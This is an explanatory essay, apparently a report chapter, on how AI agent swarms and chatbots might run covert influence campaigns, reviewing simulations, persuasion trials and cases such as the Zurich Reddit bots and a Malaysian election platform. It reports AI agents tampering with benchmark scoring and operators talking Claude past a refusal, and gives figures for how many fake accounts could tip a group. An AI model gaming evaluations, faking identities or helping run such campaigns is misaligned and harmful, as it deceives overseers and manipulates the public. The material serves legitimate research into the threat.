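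In the common-goal column, agents had no list of their teammates' names, yet 82% of each agent's re-shares went to the other nine campaign agents, which made up only 18% of the accounts it could re-share. The hashtag probably helped agents recognise teammates, because at the start only a teammate could have posted it. A shared goal and a recognisable slogan may be enough to produce a cluster of accounts that all promote each other.

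### IO Factory: a campaign with a manager

IO Factory, the simulator by Olejnik and colleagues, is much larger and has looser central control. A manager agent guides the operator agents but cannot post, and the operators choose their own actions on a simulated platform. The remaining agents are "civilians" with their own personas and places in the network. They read, post and react, and the simulator tracks their opinions.

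Each opinion is a number from 0 to 10, such as a civilian's trust in public institutions. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model acting as a judge rates whether the post is relevant to that opinion, which way it points, how persuasive it is and how confident the rating is. A fixed formula then calculates the change in opinion:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

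The judge supplies the persuasiveness, direction and confidence. The other terms come from the civilian's profile and history and from settings the researchers choose. Suppose a post against public institutions scores 0.6 for persuasiveness and 0.9 for confidence, the civilian's trust in the source is 0.5, and the update rate is 0.1. If this is the first exposure and the personal weight is 1, trust in institutions falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027 points. If the researchers had set the update rate to 0.2, the same post would have lowered trust by twice as much.

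The main measure, directional lift, is the difference in average opinion change between a run with the campaign and a matched run without it. It is positive when opinion moves the way the campaign intended. The main experiments used 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, all running on Google's Gemma 4 31B, and repeated each matched pair of runs 13 times.

| Campaign goal | Directional lift, in points out of 10 | Encounters that changed an opinion | Civilians' posts on the topic |
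|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three lifts were statistically significant, so the simulator reliably produces them under these settings. The last column is harder to interpret because topics weren't counted in the matched runs, and civilians might have been talking about public institutions anyway. Still, the two campaigns that shared a run had almost the same lift, although civilians posted about Russia nearly three times as often as about eating insects. How often civilians post about a subject may be a poor guide to how far their opinions have moved, at least in this model.

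The runs provide less evidence about coordination. The simulator's score for coordinated posting was 1.000 in every campaign run, so it can't show what affects coordination. The matched runs removed both the manager and the operators, so they don't show whether 1,000 operators would have done as well without the manager. A larger run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, showed only that the software could handle a campaign of that size.

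### Agreement without a plan

Agents can also settle on a common choice when none of them is trying to lead the group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested this with a naming game. In the standard version, 24 copies of the same model played in random pairs, and each agent picked one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each prompt listed the agent's last five encounters but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

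With three of the four models tested, every agent was using the same letter by round 15. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Testing the agents one at a time would not have predicted which letter a group would favour. In games with only two letters, Q and M, individual agents chose each about equally often at first, but the groups ended up favouring one. Llama 3.1 agents almost always kept a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure. By their third encounter, their different histories had begun to make them favour M, and each success with M made the next more likely. An operator who runs a swarm without a controller could therefore end up with a slogan or an argument that nobody chose.

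The researchers then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added a committed minority, meaning agents that used the other letter whatever happened. If the minority was large enough, the whole group switched. The size needed depended heavily on the model and on which letter the group was using. In one case a single agent in a group of 48 (2%) was enough, while in another it took 16 agents out of 24 (67%), which is a majority. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the weaker letter with no committed agents. In an experiment with human groups, the threshold was about 25%.

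The threshold also depends on the committed agents' positions in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) scaled the game to as many as 100,000 agents by replacing live models with tables of how four models respond to each possible history. They measured thresholds in networks of 10,000 agents, some of which had a few very well-connected members. In those networks, the median minority needed to overturn a convention was 3% if it held the best-connected positions, 16% if its members were placed at random, and 35% if it held the least-connected positions. Well-connected agents take part in more encounters, so they influence more of the group.

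These figures come from a game in which agents changed other agents' choices and neither option was better. They don't show how many fake accounts an operator would need to change residents' minds about a bypass. Results from small groups may also not hold for large ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that outcomes change non-linearly with group size, in ways that differ between models.

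### What simulations can establish

Some critics doubt that the naming game shows agents organising themselves. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most recognised it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that everyone would converge. The models may have learned all this from published research, so the "emergent" convention could come from their training data.

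In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli note that the models they questioned treated the game as having two players. In a large group, sticking rigidly to the first letter that worked would prevent general agreement, because different pairs start with different letters. If the agents were just following the textbook strategy, a committed minority also could not have overturned an established convention. The reply is convincing on this narrower point, although the agents' habits must still come from their training in some way.

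In a simulated influence operation, the origin of those habits matters much more for the citizens than for the campaign agents. Even if campaign agents share each other's posts because their training data described campaigns doing so, a real operator could use the same model to the same effect. But if simulated citizens adopt a hashtag because the training data described people adopting hashtags, the experiment shows nothing new about citizens. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) argues that researchers have to demonstrate that such agents respond for the same reasons as people, and cannot assume it from realistic output. A systematic review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that the field had not dealt with this problem adequately.

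Orlando and colleagues report that ordinary agents re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average under a common goal and 1.19 times with deliberation. These figures describe how Llama 3.3 behaves when it plays an American voter. The lifts reported in IO Factory are further removed from human behavior, because a model judges the post and a formula changes the opinion. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

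Small design choices can also change the outcome. Two of the researchers behind the ten-agent campaign, Ye and Ferrara, later co-wrote *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The team gave agents the same persona in different layouts, such as a paragraph or a table, and had them play a game in which they could cooperate or betray each other. The layout alone shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but the same change made a difference of one point with another model. The team ran each condition 30 times, whereas the ten-agent campaign had three runs per regime, one model and one set of prompts, so the campaign's exact numbers deserve little weight.

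The campaigns' agents also made up a large share of all accounts: 20% in the study by Orlando and colleagues, 10% in the study by Ren and colleagues and 9% in IO Factory's main runs. An operator could plausibly reach those shares in Port Ellery's Facebook group, but hardly on a whole platform.

The evidence that agents can coordinate is stronger, partly because it no longer comes only from simulations. Passaro and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into an incident in July 2026. About 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised joint projects to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, these agents could pass files directly to one another and did not have to pose as two hundred different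 people to neighbours who might question them.

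## How far AI-written messages persuade, and what tailoring adds

If one of those neighbours questions Martin and later comes to support the bypass, Martin's agent may have persuaded them, or they may have been changing their mind anyway. Researchers use random assignment to tell these possibilities apart. They ask a group of people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then give a randomly chosen part of the group a persuasive message or conversation, give the rest something unrelated, and ask everyone again. Since only chance decides who gets what, a gap between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the message or conversation.

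Suppose both groups start at an average of 45. The people who talk to Martin end at 56 and the others at 47. Martin's group moved 11 points and the comparison group moved 2 without him, so the effect is 9 percentage points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so this does not mean that 9% of people switched sides. Some researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, to compare studies with different scales. Researchers measure decay by asking again weeks or months later. If the gap has shrunk from 9 points to 3, a third of the effect has survived.

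In an influential early trial, published in *Science* in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and that the effect persisted at a two-month follow-up. The average reduction across nine such trials is 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). In 2026, Costello and other colleagues found that models can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories.

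### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade the participant to take one side on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

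Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The conversation was 41% more persuasive, a difference of 2.9 points, so the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points, which is still sizeable for a short text. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that written messages moved opinion, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

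Hackenburg and colleagues varied a model's instructions to find out what made it persuasive. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the other person's moral values was less effective than the simple instruction. Across the eight strategies they tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

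Training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The team used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would shift someone's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator who uses a small open-weight model to avoid detection by the big AI companies therefore loses less persuasive power than the model's size would suggest.

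Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the models' 466,769 claims with software they had validated against professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

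The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Even so, an operator who only wants to persuade people has no reason to remove the errors.

Elections are a harder test because many voters already have a candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which people were randomly assigned to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Three to five rounds of conversation shifted preferences more than political video adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The chatbots moved people towards the candidate they had liked less, and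 Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that false claims worked as well as true ones. However, Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which a covert operator would hide.

### Champion debaters and the speed of typing

The experiments above usually compared AI persuasion with no persuasion, but an operator choosing between agents and staff would want to know how AI compares with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in 18,978 conversations, again with participants in Britain. They did not learn whether their partner was a person or a model. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers. The best in each expert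 group could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Effect, in points | Lead of unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

The last row matters most for covert campaigns. Unrestricted models answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' pace and length, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants also rated the restricted models as more human.

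Martin cannot pass for a retired ferry mechanic if he sends his neighbours 300 words in under a second. An agent posing as a person has to give up much of what makes AI more persuasive than people, at least in live chat. It gives up less on a forum, where readers expect long replies and cannot see how fast the author typed. Even when slowed down, the AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, and the consultant can run two hundred such agents.

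Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

In September 2026, the team followed up with 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A separate experiment asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect of a single conversation evidently mostly fades within months, but it is still unknown whether the effects of many conversations would add up.

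### Personal data adds little on average

Much of the worry about AI propaganda concerns messages tailored to the reader's age, job, politics or fears. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found some support for this worry in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2024; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), a trial in which participants debated either a person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but its advantage shrank without that information.

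By contrast, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages, some tailored to the reader, and found that tailoring added little (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024). *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on personalised persuasion, contrasts Salvi's result with large studies in which microtargeting barely improved on a strong generic prompt.

The two trials made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to. For their main result, Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4, given personal data, with human debaters, which combines the benefits of the data and of using GPT-4. Hackenburg and Margetts isolated the effect of the data by comparing tailored and untailored messages from the same model. Their participants also read a message and could not reply, whereas in a debate a model can use personal data to tailor each response.

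But the chance to reply cannot explain the whole difference. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways to personalise conversations. The simplest gave the model the participant's opinion and the reasons for it. The others trained models on data that also included age, gender and party. Together the three methods added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the average effect, and none added more than one point in any study. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Data likely adds so little to a conversation in part because people say what bothers them. If a neighbour tells Martin that the bypass will ruin the harbour, his agent can answer that objection without any personal data about the neighbour.

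Tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, a 2026 paper on charity appeals, reports two studies that compared generic messages with correctly and wrongly personalised ones. Correct personalisation raised donations in only one of the studies. Messages that assumed the wrong things about the reader did worse than generic ones in both. Operators often have to guess people's traits, so some of their tailored messages will make wrong assumptions about the reader.

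*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, by El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, tested tailored text in real adverts on Meta's platforms. The adverts targeted four groups in Britain: women, men, people aged 18 to 24, and people over 55. Each group was shown an advert with no text, one with generic text and three with tailored text, which adapted the language, introduced themes associated with the group, or stressed suitable details from the advertised article. Tailoring did not significantly raise engagement, and for some groups it lowered it. When asked which version their peers would like, older adults favoured the one that had significantly reduced engagement among people their age. The article was not political, so the study did not directly test effects on votes, but its results are a reason for caution about relying on the preferences people state in surveys.

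### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

The researchers' software randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, the software first used another model to guess the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, it used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, ran a knockout tournament between them with a language model as judge, and posted the winner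 after a random delay.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, gives these results:

| Source of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI accounts did far better than ordinary users, but several things may have widened the gap. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted by their authors, leaving 478. If people delete posts partly because of how the discussion went, the remaining sample is skewed. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%. This is well below 17%, though still well above the human rate. Deltas are also public gestures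 on a forum where people go to have their minds changed, and nobody asked the users who gave them what they believed a month later.

Comments personalised through profiling beat generic ones by about one percentage point, far too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence of one.

The AI accounts also lied about who they were. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after the forum's moderators released them. The accounts claimed an identity in 43% of these comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. The Zurich researchers did not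 randomise these claims, so nobody can tell how much of the accounts' success came from good arguments and how much from invented identities and experiences.

None of the forum's users had consented to the experiment. The researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and told the moderators only afterward. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that they had checked every comment for harm. A university ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but the university said the risks were minimal and suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

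That defence is weak because checking each comment for harmful content does not detect the harm to users who confide in a rape victim who does not exist. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and noted that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on its users. Jaidka and Ahmed report that Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers abandoned the study.

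### Malaysia, constituency by constituency

Companies sell tailoring despite the weak evidence for it. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company behind the Malaysian election platform, marketed its product as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", according to documents that Anthropic obtained. In public, the company passed the product off as a defence against disinformation.

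Most of the experiments measured whether a message works better when a model adapts it to the reader. The platform also profiled all 222 constituencies, which helped its users decide which places and disputes to concentrate on. Concentrating effort this way could help them even if tailored wording adds nothing, because a few hundred votes can decide a close constituency but not a safe one.

The platform also had a news site, Malaysia Pulse, which collected real Malaysian reporting, used Claude to rewrite it several times and published the results under invented bylines. The platform's operators produced dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Claude identified one dossier as political defamation and refused some of the requests, but the operators negotiated milder wording and carried on. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's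 communications regulator, apparently without success.

Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had spread to real communities. Customers could not tell from the dashboards of fake likes and views whether a message written for one constituency worked better there than a message written for the whole country.

### Could a swarm run millions of experiments?

Operators might not need theories about voters if their agents could learn what works by trial and error. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms with enough feedback "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions at machine speed. An A/B test shows two versions of a message to different people and compares their responses. A model can easily write a million pairs of versions, but finding enough people to read them is harder.

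Suppose 2% of the people who see a post engage with it by liking, sharing or commenting, and the operator wants to detect a version that raises this to 2.2%. A standard approximation gives the number of views that each version needs:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the usual rate of engagement and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of catching a real one. With p = 0.02 and δ = 0.002:

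n ≈ 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.000004 = 78,400

The test needs 78,400 views of each version, or 156,800 in total. A million such tests would need about 157 billion views, roughly 19 for every person on Earth.

Larger differences are much easier to detect. The table shows how many posts from small accounts a test would need, based on the 57 views of the least popular tweet in the Rybar-linked user's batch.

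| Rise in engagement | Views per version | Posts per version at 57 views each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.2% | 78,400 | 1,376 |
| 2% to 2.5% | 12,544 | 221 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,136 | 56 |
| 2% to 4% | 784 | 14 |

At this rate, the imaginary campaign of 1,000 personas and 300,000 posts a month would get 17.1 million views. That is enough for 109 tests of the smallest difference in the table, or almost 11,000 tests if the operator looked only for versions that doubled engagement. So a large swarm could run a useful number of crude experiments, but not millions.

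Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each view comes from a different real person. The same people tend to see an account's posts repeatedly, and some of the views would come from other agents. If Port Ellery has 20,000 residents, each would have to see each version about four times for it to reach 78,400 views. When two versions are equally good, about one test in twenty will still produce a false winner, and a swarm that copies winners automatically will copy those too.

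Some operators have large enough audiences for such a test. The most popular tweet in the Rybar-linked batch had more than 150,000 views, so two like it would be enough. State media can also draw on established audiences. Anthropic matched one Claude-written item to a post on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel that had about 2,000 views. At that rate, each version of a message would need around 39 posts. Advertisers can buy views, and the platforms themselves have the most. A typical covert network of new accounts has no comparable audience. The Malaysian platform's artificial views would not help, because views from bots provide no information about voters.

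Meta's tool for testing adverts on real people gives each version a separate audience, but its delivery system then picks the people within that audience who seem most likely to engage. El Fraihi and colleagues therefore warn that a difference in results between two adverts may come from who saw them rather than from their content.

Even a perfect test of engagement would not measure persuasion. Residents who already support the bypass may share a post about lorries outside the school, and opponents may reply angrily. Both count as engagement, though nobody has changed their mind. A swarm that optimises for engagement may therefore only get better at provoking people who would have responded anyway.

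To measure persuasion, the operator would have to ask people what they think and know which of them had seen the posts. By the same approximation, the number of people needed in each group is 16 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.36 requires about 120 people per group, and an effect of 0.034 about 13,800. Asking people's opinions beforehand can reduce these numbers. Some operators run surveys, such as the Russian network that polled Americans about Kirill Dmitriev. But a survey needs real respondents and takes days, so agents cannot repeat it thousands of times an hour.

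### From paid attention to a passing glance

Both effects in that calculation come from an experiment by Velez and colleagues, who built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly gave some participants a version with secret instructions. For the next eight weeks, it argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

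Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the 0.36 from a single open conversation. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign would have shifted it by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot running the hidden campaign raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the subject did come up, it was usually in passing, with a median of 54 relevant words per conversation, against 212 in the open conversation. Among people who received at least one of the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. Participants also rated this chatbot as more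 biased than other participants rated the normal version, and they were less willing to keep using it.

A chatbot that keeps mentioning basic income seems odd, while Martin can bring up the bypass in a local Facebook group without surprising anyone. Fake residents may therefore get more chances to make their case. But people asked the chatbot for help and read its answers, and they had a month to come to trust it. Someone scrolling through a feed may not read Martin's post at all, whereas participants in the debate experiments were paid about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation.

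Suppose 3% of Port Ellery's voters get into a real argument with one of the agents, and each moves 10 points towards the bypass. The average shift across all the town's voters is 0.3 points. If 40% of that lasts a month, it falls to 0.12 points. A shift of that size could decide a very close vote, as Velez and colleagues say of their own small effect, but it is far smaller than the 10 points among those who argued. The consultant might do better with the other 97%, who will never argue with Martin but may glance at the comments and conclude that everyone else wants the bypass.

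## How false agreement is manufactured

People who glance at the comments under a local news story often take away little more than roughly how many commenters are for and against. An operator who controls enough of the comments can change that count without winning any arguments. This creates synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a summary of the paper by Schroeder and colleagues, presents synthetic consensus as the main danger of AI swarms, ahead of false content.

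### From a few posts to "everyone"

Suppose the consultant in Port Ellery wants residents to believe that the town has already made up its mind about the bypass.

The agents first spread out across different groups. Martin complains to the harbour group about lorries, an invented school secretary writes to a parents' group about a dangerous crossing, and an invented baker complains to a shop owners' group about late deliveries. They give different reasons and never mention each other. A resident who belongs to two of these groups sees what look like people with little in common reaching the same conclusion separately. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to do this across political divides as well, so that a view seems to have support on both sides.

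Other agents then like the posts and reply to them. An Iranian network that Meta removed in 2026 used both steps in Nigeria and South Africa. Its personas, including researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates, posted in local activists' Facebook groups. Other fake accounts commented on the network's posts to make them look popular.

Most social media feeds rank posts partly by engagement, and a like from an agent can look the same as a like from a neighbour. Thirty quick replies to Martin's post may put it in front of residents who would never have seen it otherwise, without anyone paying to promote it.

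Finally, those residents mistake the repetition for independent support. Some join in because they agree, and some opponents keep quiet because they think they are outnumbered. Others pass the argument on to friends who trust them. After a week, even the consultant may not know how much of the support is manufactured.

Any of these steps can fail. A moderator may refuse to let Martin into the group, the ranking system may give the replies no weight, or residents may not care what the baker thinks.

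### What is false when every post is true

This campaign misleads people about how many residents want the bypass. Two hundred appear to support it, but none of them exists. A fact-checker could still approve every post, because lorries do pass the school, the crossing is dangerous, and "I'd like a bypass" is an opinion.

A false claim and a synthetic consensus therefore need different corrections. If Martin wrote that the bypass would cost nothing, the council could correct the claim by publishing the budget. But more facts about the road would not show how many of its supporters are real.

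Genuine campaigns can look similar from outside. A residents' association might email its 300 members a paragraph to post, and the harbour group would fill up with near-identical comments. One way to tell them apart is to ask how many supporters would remain if the organiser disappeared. The association's campaign would still have 300 people who want a bypass, while the swarm's would have only a construction firm.

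### What a thousand voices are worth

In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst argue that democratic debate depends on independent voices, and that this independence collapses when one operator can speak "through thousands of masks".

Suppose residents guess how many minutes the bypass would take off the drive to the hospital. Some guess too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel and the average can be better than most individual guesses. But if they have all read the same optimistic leaflet, they will tend to guess too high, and averaging will not remove the error they share.

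The correlation between two people's errors, written ρ (rho), is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always match. If each guess has a variance of σ², and every pair of guesses has the same correlation, the variance of the average of n guesses is:

σ² / n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent guesses, the variance would be just σ² / n. So n correlated guesses are only as informative as this smaller number of independent ones:

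effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 voices and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. The table shows other cases.

| Voices | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent voices cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between voices. At a correlation of 0.1, increasing a crowd from 100 voices to 10,000 adds less than one independent voice, although the crowd looks a hundred times larger.

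A reader who assumes that the voices are independent will be far too confident. If guesses typically miss by about 10 minutes (a standard deviation of 10), the average of 1,000 independent guesses has a margin of error of about 0.6 minutes. With a correlation of 0.1 between guesses, the true margin is about 6 minutes.

Even without a swarm, people's opinions are always somewhat correlated, because neighbours read the same newspaper and talk to each other. The formula gives a swarm too much weight, because it treats the voices as honest guesses that share errors. Even at a correlation of 1, it counts a thousand identical voices as one. The agents in Port Ellery would support the bypass whether it saved ten minutes or none, so their comments contain no information about whether it is a good idea.

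Fake voices also shift the result. Suppose 50 real residents comment on the bypass, 20 for and 30 against, and a reader treats them as a random sample of the town. The reader would estimate support at 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. If 40 agents then add comments in favour, the reader sees 60 supporters out of 90 and estimates support at 67%, with a margin of about 10 points. The reader is further from the truth but more certain. Eleven agents would have been enough to make supporters the majority.

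Correlation between comments matters when residents use them to judge whether the bypass is a good idea, but much less when they want to know how many people support it. If 300 real residents support the bypass because they all read the same leaflet, they may have only one reason between them, but they still count as 300 supporters. Invented residents distort both judgements. Polls and public consultations are supposed to count people more carefully than comment sections do, but operators can fake those too.

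### One false upvote

A reader who misjudges how many people agree might still ignore that apparent agreement. To test whether visible approval changes what people do, researchers have to separate its effect from that of quality, because good comments attract approval anyway.

*Social influence bias*, a 2013 paper by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, reports an experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. For five months, the researchers randomly gave some new comments a false vote. It was the first vote each of those comments received, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

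When researchers gave a comment a false upvote, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to upvote it. These comments ended up with average scores 25% higher than comments the researchers left alone, and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score.

False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but they also prompted other users to correct them with upvotes, and the two reactions cancelled out. An operator would therefore gain more from upvoting its own posts than from downvoting its opponents'. Duncan Watts, who has studied social influence, suggested to MIT News that the difference might come from a general habit of positive voting on that site, in which case it may not hold elsewhere.

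Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concludes that changed opinions were a significant part of how false votes influenced later voting. The team observed the same users many times to test whether false upvotes had instead attracted a friendlier set of voters. False votes drew attention to comments and led more people to vote, but the team found little evidence that they attracted different kinds of people. The same users did change how often they voted up rather than down.

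The effect also varied by subject. Upvotes attracted more upvotes in the sections on politics, culture and society, and business, but not in those on economics, IT, fun or general news. The economist Matthew O. Jackson asked whether the difference depended on how subjective or emotional the issues were, but this can't be determined from the experiment. It is worrying that politics was among the susceptible subjects, because an influence operation could exploit this.

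These results concern votes on comments, and a person can upvote a comment about taxes without changing their mind about taxes. The gain may also be small in absolute terms, since 25% adds one point to a comment that would otherwise have scored four. But each comment got only one false vote, and the consultant in Port Ellery can supply two hundred.

### More voices, and where to put them

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), by Song and colleagues, comes closer to testing the effect of a swarm. People discussed social issues with either one AI agent or several. The researchers kept the content of the conversation the same, so the larger groups made no additional arguments. People who talked with several agents still felt more pressure to agree and moved further towards the agents' position. However, the agents talked directly to each participant, which is much harder to ignore than a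 row of comments.

Groups can also change abruptly once enough members push in the same direction. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), using a version of the naming game that other researchers later gave to AI agents. Members of an online group were paired up, each chose a name for a face in a picture, and they earned money when their names matched. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added committed participants who always used the same alternative. Minorities below about 25% of the group failed to change the name, while larger ones generally succeeded, and in one case a single additional person made the difference.

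If this threshold applied to Port Ellery, the number of agents needed would depend on the size of the community. The consultant would need 20 agents in a harbour group with 60 active members, since 20 out of 80 is 25%. Two hundred agents could therefore reach the threshold in ten such groups. The consultant would need more than 6,600 agents to reach it in a whole town of 20,000.

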